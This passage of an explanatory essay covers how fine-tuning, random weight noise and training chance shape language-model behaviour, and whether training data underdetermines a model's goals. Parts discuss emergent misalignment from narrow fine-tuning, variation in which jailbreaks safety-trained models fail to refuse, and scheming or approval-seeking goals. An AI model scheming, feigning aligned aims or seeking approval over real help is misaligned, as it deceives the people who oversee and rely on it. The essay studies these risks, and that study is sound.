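Flatness measures how far the weights can move before the loss rises, but not how much the model's behaviour can change along the way. Developers routinely change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a much smaller set of examples, and the weights usually stay close to their pretrained values.

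### Fine-tuning in a random subspace

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many numbers fine-tuning really needs to adjust. Instead of training all D weights, they trained a short list z of d numbers and calculated the weights as

w = w₀ + Pz

where w₀ is the list of pretrained weights and P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns. If d is 200, training can reach only a 200-dimensional slice of weight space, and chance decides which slice. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which this restricted training reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning.

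For RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with about 355 million weights, the intrinsic dimension was only about 200 on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The 90% threshold is lenient, though. If ordinary fine-tuning scores 85% on a yes-or-no test, a score of 76.5% is enough, and that captures only about three quarters of the improvement over guessing.

A random 200-dimensional slice will usually meet the set of good weights only if that set has nearly as many dimensions as the whole space. Similarly, a line in a random direction will hit a wall but almost certainly miss a given wire. The result therefore suggests that the task imposes roughly 200 constraints and leaves the other directions free.

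These directions are free with respect to the new task, but they may not be free with respect to the pretraining loss. Suppose the toy model y = abx has the weights (2, 3), and someone fine-tunes it to a slope of 7. Adding about 0.19 to both weights is enough, so training needs to adjust only one number, the amount added. Most other directions would also work. The flat direction of the original loss, (2, −3), would not, because ab never rises above 6 along it. Fine-tuning with few parameters succeeds because it can move the weights in directions that affect the output.

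Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a smaller RoBERTa model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension fell throughout pretraining, even though this stage used none of the tasks' training data. Among public models, larger ones tended to need fewer dimensions.

### Thirteen trained numbers

The most common way to fine-tune with few parameters is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

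W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while an A with 8 columns and a B with 8 rows contain only 65,536 numbers in total. AB can be large, but its rank is at most 8, so adding it to W can change the layer's output in at most eight independent directions.

Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in a model with 8 billion parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. For each weight matrix, they found the two directions in which it stretches its input most, and restricted training to recombining them. They set each recombination by multiplying a few trained numbers by fixed random matrices, and used the same trained numbers for many weight matrices.

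They used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 7,500 school-level word problems from GSM8K. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training made the successful solutions more probable. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Those 13 numbers altered nearly every entry of the matrices, so a small amount of information changed billions of weights.

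Some of this improvement probably came from learning how to present an answer, since another group had measured 88.2% for the same model before this training. The results on harder mathematics are more convincing. On six tests, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the necessary knowledge and that training only had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers, and Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data contained similar problems.

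Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tested an even simpler change. They left all the weights alone and learned one vector per layer, which they added to the residual stream at every position of every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vectors contained about 40,000 learned numbers, while LoRA trained 9.2 million. Because the added vectors are the same for every question, the original network has to compute whatever makes one answer differ from another.

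Fine-tuning can also add something new. Gröger and colleagues taught models an arbitrary letter cipher and an arbitrary table of words, neither of which the models could have learned in pretraining, and the added vectors again worked as well as LoRA.

The fine-tuning examples did not determine the vectors precisely. When the researchers made the trained vectors 1.8 times as long, or rotated them by up to 50 degrees, the models typically kept at least half of the improvement. Mixtures of two vectors from different seeds typically kept about 99% of the improvement, so the vectors also lay in one connected region.

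### Random samples around a trained model

If many small changes improve a model, random ones might too. Gan and Isola (2026) tested this in *Neural Thickets* by adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models. They measured what share of the altered models scored at least as well as the original.

On GSM8K, this share rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. Gan and Isola describe large models as surrounded by a thicket of task experts. The altered models that did best on one task often did worse on others.

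If noise shifted scores up and down at random without any overall effect, about half of the altered models would match or beat the original, which is not far below 64%. The rise from 0% to 64% is therefore largely evidence that bigger models tolerate this noise better, as they also tolerate rounding better. But Gan and Isola also did a count of only the samples that improved accuracy by a set margin, such as 5%, and these became more common with size too.

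They turned the finding into a training method that samples 5,000 sets of weights, tests each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50, and combines the answers of those 50 models by vote. On Countdown, this raised the score of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 64.8% to 85.0%, and on most tasks it matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training compute. Some of the improvement came from better formatting. For a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, fixing the format of answers that were already right added 19.0 percentage points, and correcting wrong answers added 12.3.

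Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these improvements and then obtained similar ones without changing the weights. They gave each token in the vocabulary a random bonus or penalty, kept these values the same for all questions, and selected and voted as before. The table shows the results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown.

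| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 66.6% |
| Noise in the weights, then selection and voting | 91.8% |
| Noise in the token scores, then selection and voting | 91.6% |
| 50 ordinary samples from the original model, then voting | 92.0% |

Voting alone therefore explains the improvement in this case. Selection did little to improve single models. The best one gained 11 points on the examples used to select it, but only 2.4 on new ones. On new Countdown problems, selected models averaged 69.7%, unselected ones 69.4% and the original 67.7%. Most of this small gain came from adding noise, whether or not the models were then selected, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that many expert models lie close to the original.

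Dufour and colleagues leave open that the neighbourhood may have useful structure, and they tested nothing larger than 7 billion parameters. Gröger and colleagues found some evidence of such structure. For each model, they selected the 20 best of 300 noisy copies and tested them on new questions. On GSM8K, at least one selected copy still beat the original for 12 of 18 models, although on average only a fifth of the selected copies did. They also ran the search on nine other behaviours, such as answering in a given language. It succeeded more often for behaviours whose trained vectors could vary more without losing their effect.

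Pretraining is necessary for any of this. Gan and Isola found that their method scored close to zero on networks with no pretraining, whatever their size. They also trained a small network to continue curves, and found that the variety of behaviour near the trained weights depended on the variety of the pretraining data. After pretraining on waves, straight lines and several other shapes, nearby weights gave many different continuations, some of which fitted a new line well, but after pretraining on straight lines alone they gave nearly the same continuation.

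### Does longer training make a model easier or harder to change?

These results may be compatible with the evidence that longer pretraining makes models more fragile, because the studies varied different things and measured different effects.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | 4 to 128 billion training tokens | Perplexity on web text after noise or fine-tuning | More damage with more tokens |
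| Gan and Isola | 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | Task accuracy after noise | More samples match or beat the original in larger models |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | Up to 200,000 pretraining steps | Numbers needed to learn a task | Fewer with more steps |
| Gröger and colleagues | 1 billion to 3.9 trillion training tokens | Task accuracy after adding trained vectors | More tasks within reach with more tokens |

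Gan and Isola's result is about model size, so it doesn't contradict a result about the number of pretraining tokens. The last two studies did vary the length of pretraining, but they measured how easily a model learns a task, not how well it keeps predicting ordinary text.

A model's speed of further learning and the damage it suffers from random noise in its weights can increase together. In the toy model y = abx, both nearly triple when the weights (a, b) move from (2, 3) to (1, 6), because the output responds more strongly to the weights. If longer training increases this response in a language model, small steps can teach the model more but also damage it more.

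Longer pretraining can still make a model harder to fine-tune. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned small models on mathematics, code and other tasks at a fixed high learning rate, pretraining beyond a certain point made the models worse even at the task they were learning. Lower learning rates reduced the damage but could also limit how much a model learned. A model pretrained for longer may be able to gain more abilities through fine-tuning, but may also need more careful fine-tuning to gain them.

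### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change how it behaves on others. For example, training a model on risky financial advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If such changes left the pretraining loss the same, that would mean the pretraining data had left much of the model's behaviour undetermined.

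Narrow fine-tuning usually raises the loss on ordinary text. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, perplexity on web text rose after fine-tuning on mathematics, code or questions about social situations, and rose more at higher learning rates. The models were small and the tasks were ordinary, so these results don't show how much the loss rises when a model becomes broadly misaligned.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives indirect evidence from 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and averaged the difference between the two models' internal vectors at each of the first five tokens.

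The average difference showed what the fine-tuning was about. For a model trained on risky financial advice, it corresponded to words such as "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added a multiple of the difference to the model's vectors and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced an advertisement for high-growth stocks. An AI agent given such results identified the general aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

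Removing the difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning data but better on unrelated data. The difference had therefore made predictions on unrelated text worse, slightly or considerably depending on the model. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. Continuing to train on ordinary text can thus prevent some side effects of fine-tuning.

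A broad change in behaviour can have very little effect on the average loss, as can an error on the rare input in y = ax + bz. Suppose the conversations in which a fine-tuned model behaves differently make up one in 10,000 tokens of the pretraining text. If the model's loss on those tokens rises by 5 nats, its average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats, far less than the loss caused by disagreement between training runs with different seeds.

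### When a model trains on its own samples

Reinforcement learning raises a different objection to the idea that data determines a model. The pretraining corpus is fixed before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model trains on text it generates, and each update affects what it generates next. Two runs with the same problems and rewards can therefore train on different text.

Suppose a model can solve a problem by either of two methods, both of which succeed 80% of the time, and at first it uses each method half the time. If the first method happens to succeed more often in one batch, training makes the model more likely to use it in the next. Since both methods earn the same average reward, the rewards don't push the model back towards an even split. With another random seed, the model might end up mostly using the second method instead.

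Pretraining would correct this drift. If half of the relevant passages in a corpus use each method, a model that gives each a 50% probability has an average loss of 1 bit on the choice. A model that gives one method a 90% probability has an average loss of about 1.74 bits, so further training moves it back towards 50%. Developers can similarly limit drift in reinforcement learning by penalising predictions that differ from the original model's. Morris and colleagues used no such penalty when they trained on GSM8K alone, and only a weak one when they trained on harder problems.

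The objection matters more as developers devote more of their compute to reinforcement learning. If chance early in this training determines which of a model's habits it reinforces, knowing the pretraining corpus, the problems and the rewards won't be enough to predict the model's final behaviour.

One reply is that pretraining still determines what small changes can achieve. Gröger and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning 15 versions of OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in pretraining, on the same examples. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, their added vectors raised text classification accuracy from 57% to 86%. On science questions and several other kinds of task, neither the vectors nor LoRA did better than always giving the most common answer until the model had been pretrained on about 105 billion tokens.

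The necessary change also became smaller with more training. At 9 billion tokens, LoRA could get the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but one vector per layer worked for only seven or eight. At 105 billion tokens, the vectors worked for at least 38. These experiments used examples with known answers instead of reinforcement learning, so they support the reply only indirectly.

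The rewards also contain little information, since a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per solution. Morris and colleagues made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four solutions per problem in each pass, so the rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Nearly everything the model knew about language and arithmetic must have come from earlier training.

A short run of reinforcement learning can add only a limited amount to a model, but one bit is enough to choose between two methods, so different runs may still select different behaviours from those that pretraining made available. The limit is also weaker for long runs, which can move the weights much further. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't undermine the claim about pretraining and ordinary text, but it weakens any claim that the pretraining data determines how the finished model behaves.

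### Free directions and free behaviour

A model with more free directions does not necessarily have more freedom in its behaviour. The attention heads of the largest Delphi model have roughly 35 million free directions, but moving along them never changes the output. By contrast, Morris and colleagues trained just 13 numbers, and some settings of those numbers solve many more problems than others. The 13 numbers take up 208 bits, enough to specify up to 2²⁰⁸ different models.

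A direction that changes behaviour doesn't have to be strictly free either. A step along a steep direction can replace one habit with another while raising the average loss by less than the tolerance, provided the step is short or the habit seldom matters in ordinary text. The number of free directions therefore doesn't measure how much a model's behaviour can vary. That depends on how the outputs change when the weights move, including on inputs that contribute almost nothing to the loss.

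## Behaviour on inputs the training data barely covers

Even a corpus of several trillion tokens leaves out most of what people could type into a model and covers many other situations only a few times. A model's average loss is a poor guide to its behaviour in these situations, because each one contributes so little to the average.

### How little a rare context counts

Suppose a certain kind of context occurs once in every billion tokens, and a model's loss there is 10 nats higher than it could be. That is a large error: the model gives the correct token a probability about 22,000 times too low, for example 0.004% instead of 90%. Yet the average loss rises by only

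10 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.00000001 nats

Chance differences between training runs are far larger. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a model with 50 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, using five seeds. Changing only the seed gave the loss on held-out text a standard deviation of about 0.0027. A model would have to make the 10-nat error in 270,000 equally rare contexts to raise its average loss by that much. The held-out text contained only 838 million tokens, so if such contexts are scattered at random, any particular one has a 43% chance of not appearing in it.

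Other experiments found differences of a similar size or larger. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 for a model with 300 million parameters, and changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data produced nearly as much variation. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the loss throughout training instead of at the end. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on three separate samples of text from the same source and found the smallest differences.

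| Experiment | Parameters | What differed between runs | Typical difference in loss | Multiple of the rare context's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50 million | Seed | 0.0027 | 270,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | 124 million | Order of the data | 0.016 | 1.6 million |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | Seed | 0.0082 | 820,000 |
| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5 billion | Sample of text | 0.0002 to 0.0032 | 21,000 to 320,000 |

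The context still affects training, because the weights are adjusted after each batch of text. It would occur about 6,000 times in the 6 trillion tokens on which Olmo 3 trained. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored facts well after training on each one 1,000 times, so a large model might well learn what to do in this context. But two models could behave completely differently in it and still have the same average loss. If the context occurred only once in a trillion tokens, Olmo 3 would have trained on it about six times.

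A model's behaviour in a rare context can also depend mainly on other text. Suppose the same weight w affects two contexts. It needs to be 6 in the common context and 7 in the rare one, which makes up a billionth of the data. The average squared error is lowest at w = 6.000000001. The data therefore determines the weight almost exactly, along with the model's behaviour in the rare context, even though that behaviour is wrong.

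### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can still behave very differently on other data.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which people stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a daily rate of

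β − 1/D

This is 0.2 if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. Early case counts therefore cannot distinguish between these two pairs. The share of the population that is infectious at the peak, however, is

1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD

which comes to 30% for the first pair and less than 5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early counts, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started. The simulated epidemic followed the model exactly, so the fault lay neither in the form of the model nor in errors in the data. Additional early counts would not have helped, but counts from later in the epidemic would.

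McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had found a similar problem in language models. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

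McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs that require an understanding of syntax. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words. On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, while guessing would give 50%. Across all pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. A model can fail on these pairs by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, an assumption that evidently does little to reduce accuracy on the standard test.

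Some differences between test scores are due to the choice of questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. The smaller version's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the paper estimates that only 0.21 would remain on a test with unlimited questions. For the larger version, it estimates that 2.08 of the 2.24 points would remain.

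The differences McCoy and colleagues found seem to reflect what the copies had learned. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that grouped the 100 copies by whether low-loss paths connected their weights. These groups were essentially the same as those based on scores for the reused-word pairs. The copies that relied on shared words and those that used syntax were in separate low-loss regions.

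But the copies agreed on some unusual inputs. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "the senators helped the managers", yet every copy scored 4% or less on passive sentences like this. All 100 copies made this error, so another seed would probably not have fixed it.

D'Amour and colleagues draw the same distinction between errors that depend on chance and errors that come from the training data. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so even the best possible model for that data would use them, and every run should share the fault. When a procedure is underspecified, by contrast, some runs may use a misleading clue while others don't.

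Several kinds of network show evidence of underspecification. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Pretraining on a much larger collection of images did not remove the problem. Across thirty fine-tuned copies of one classifier pretrained this way, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with very low contrast.

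In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. They also tested the models on sentences in which the grammar alone gave the answer, and measured how strongly each model's choices correlated with the actual share of women in different professions. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The models therefore relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees despite their similar accuracy, and the more accurate models did not consistently rely on them less.

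### Recent models

Later experiments have found both large and small differences between models trained on the same data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted a speech-recognition language model six times, changing only the order of the data and which units training temporarily switched off. The models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the same collection as the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. Choosing the model that did best on the first collection would have meant choosing the one that did worst on the second, though with only six models this reversal could be a coincidence.

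By contrast, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that, across three seeds, language models with 3 billion parameters gained similar amounts from a first stage of training on artificial data. Under one seed, however, the models became slightly worse at retrieving text word for word. The paper suggests that large batches of training text made the runs more stable. Models with similar overall gains can still differ more widely on particular questions. Three runs may also be too few to reveal an unusual one, such as the outliers that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) identified among the fifty runs in *PolyPythias*.

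In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared which prompts safety-trained models failed to refuse, across 25 data recipes. These failures correlated at 0.984 for copies of one pretraining run, 0.811 for separate runs on the same data and 0.779 for runs on different recipes. A developer who retrains a model on the same text therefore cannot assume that earlier safety tests still apply. The disagreement between separate runs also fits the evidence from ordinary prediction, where Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs agree less on rare tokens, and other researchers found that they agree less on specialised text.

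### Counting possible goals

People who study the risks of advanced AI care about underspecification because a model might behave well throughout training while pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend. *You Are What You Eat* argues that two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently in new situations. The experiments with BERT support this, but don't show how likely training is to produce an unintended goal, or even that the models had goals.

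Some people try to estimate that likelihood with a counting argument. *counting arguments in ai safety* explains the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, an X is more likely. Applied to AI, the argument is that a great many goals would lead a system to behave well in training, but very few are what its developers wanted, so training will probably produce one of the others.

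In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) respond to Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. According to the argument they criticise, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, because schemers could have a wide variety of goals, whereas non-schemers must have harmless ones. Belrose and Pope reject this reasoning because it treats every possible goal as equally likely.

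The same kind of count badly underestimates how well networks do on ordinary tests. Suppose a network has learned to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and now faces 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of answers to the new questions, and a flexible enough network could produce any of them while still getting the first 1,000 right. If every list were equally likely, the chance of getting at least 90 of the new questions right would be about 1 in 65 quadrillion. Networks regularly do this well on new questions that resemble their training data, so training doesn't pick among the possible functions with equal probability.

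Some functions correspond to many more settings of the weights than others. For example, if a network computes y = abcx and each of the weights a, b and c is either 0 or 1, it can represent only two functions, y = 0 and y = x. Seven of the eight settings give y = 0, because a single zero weight is enough, so a setting picked at random is seven times as likely to give y = 0 as y = x.

Zack M. Davis, who wrote the post *deep learning is function approximation*, thinks that simple counting arguments fail because they leave out training's bias towards simple functions. Davis allows that a more sophisticated version might succeed. It would have to estimate how likely training is to reach each solution, not just count the solutions.

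This objection refutes the simple counting argument, but it doesn't show that the intended goal is likely, because the intended goal may not be among the solutions that training favours. The bias towards simplicity also doesn't always lead to a single solution. All 100 copies of BERT had the same architecture, pretrained weights and training examples, and therefore much the same bias, yet some learned to use syntax and others did not.

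### Which solution is the simplest?

To predict a model's behaviour from its bias towards simplicity, we need a way to measure simplicity. Suppose someone fits y = ax + bz to data in which x and z are always equal and y is always six times as large. Any weights with a + b = 6 fit perfectly, however much data there is. The table shows what different solutions give for x = 10 and z = 0, an input that never occurred in training.

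| How the solution is chosen | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squared weights | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Fewest inputs, using only x | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| Fewest inputs, using only z | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from a = 2 and b = 0 | 4 | 2 | 40 |

Preferring small weights and preferring few inputs are both reasonable definitions of simplicity, but they lead to different outputs. Preferring few inputs also doesn't determine whether to use x or z. Gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts on this data, so their difference stays at its initial value of 2. If the starting weights were random, the output would therefore depend on chance.

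A commenter on Davis's post similarly objects that without an independent definition of simplicity, the theory makes no predictions about new inputs, because anything a model did could be called the simplest option afterwards. The learning coefficient from singular learning theory is a possible definition, but estimates of it for large language models are too unreliable to show which of two possible goals is simpler.

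Even with a good definition of simplicity, the simplest solution may not be the right one. Suppose a model learns from measurements with weights of up to 5 kilograms that a spring stretches 6 millimetres per kilogram. A bias towards simplicity might reliably lead it to predict 300 millimetres for 50 kilograms, but a real spring might permanently deform or break under that weight. The bias would make the model's answer predictable, but checking that answer would require knowledge of springs or more measurements.

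*You Are What You Eat* goes further and argues that a preference for simplicity could lead to unintended behaviour even if the intended behaviour fits the training distribution best. Following human values may require many detailed rules and exceptions, while a simpler rule might be right in nearly every training example. The paper uses singular learning theory to compare the two. Let Δℓ be the additional loss per token of the simpler solution, and Δλ the amount by which its learning coefficient is lower. For large n, Bayesian learning from n tokens favours the simpler solution as long as approximately

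n / ln n < Δλ / Δℓ

The total extra loss from the simpler solution's errors grows in proportion to n, while its advantage grows only with the logarithm of n, so enough data always favours the more accurate solution. But if the simpler solution is wrong only in the rare context described above, Δℓ is 0.00000001 nats. With a Δλ of 1,000, which corresponds to 2,000 ordinary parameters, the switch to the more accurate solution would come at about 2.9 trillion tokens. With a Δλ of 10,000, it would come at about 31 trillion, roughly five times the size of Olmo 3's corpus.

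These numbers only illustrate the formula, since nobody knows Δλ for a real pair of solutions and ordinary training is not Bayesian learning. *You Are What You Eat* does cite an experiment in which small transformers behaved much as the theory predicts, first approaching a simple solution and later moving to a more complex one. In that case, however, the simple solution was a general method and the complex one relied on memorising the training tasks, so the early preference for simplicity helped.

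### When the data implies the wrong behaviour

Davis concedes that developers may not know which training data would produce the behaviour they want. Much of the worry about unintended goals therefore remains, but with a different explanation. According to the counting argument, the training data allows many goals and chance may select a bad one, whereas on Davis's account training may predictably produce what the data implies, which may not be what the developers intended.

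The two accounts predict different results from repeated training runs. If chance selects the behaviour, results should vary with the seed, as they did when McCoy and colleagues swapped subjects and objects. If the data and the bias towards simplicity determine it, every run should make the same mistake, as every copy of BERT did with passive sentences. Both happened in one experiment, so neither account can explain every failure.

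Repeating a training run can reveal that a behaviour depends on chance, but agreement between runs doesn't show that the behaviour is what the developers wanted. Adding examples of a barely covered situation to the training data can help with both problems, if the developers think of the situation and can recognise the right behaviour in it.

This is especially difficult for goals. Suppose people reward a model for answers they find helpful. A model that aims to help them and a model that aims only to win their approval would give the same answers as long as the most helpful answer is also the one people like best. If all the training examples were like this, the data would fit both aims equally well, and a bias towards simplicity would favour one only if it were clearly simpler for the network to learn, which no one can yet measure. Examples in which people dislike the most helpful answer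 would distinguish between the aims, but only if the people giving the rewards recognised that answer and rewarded it anyway.
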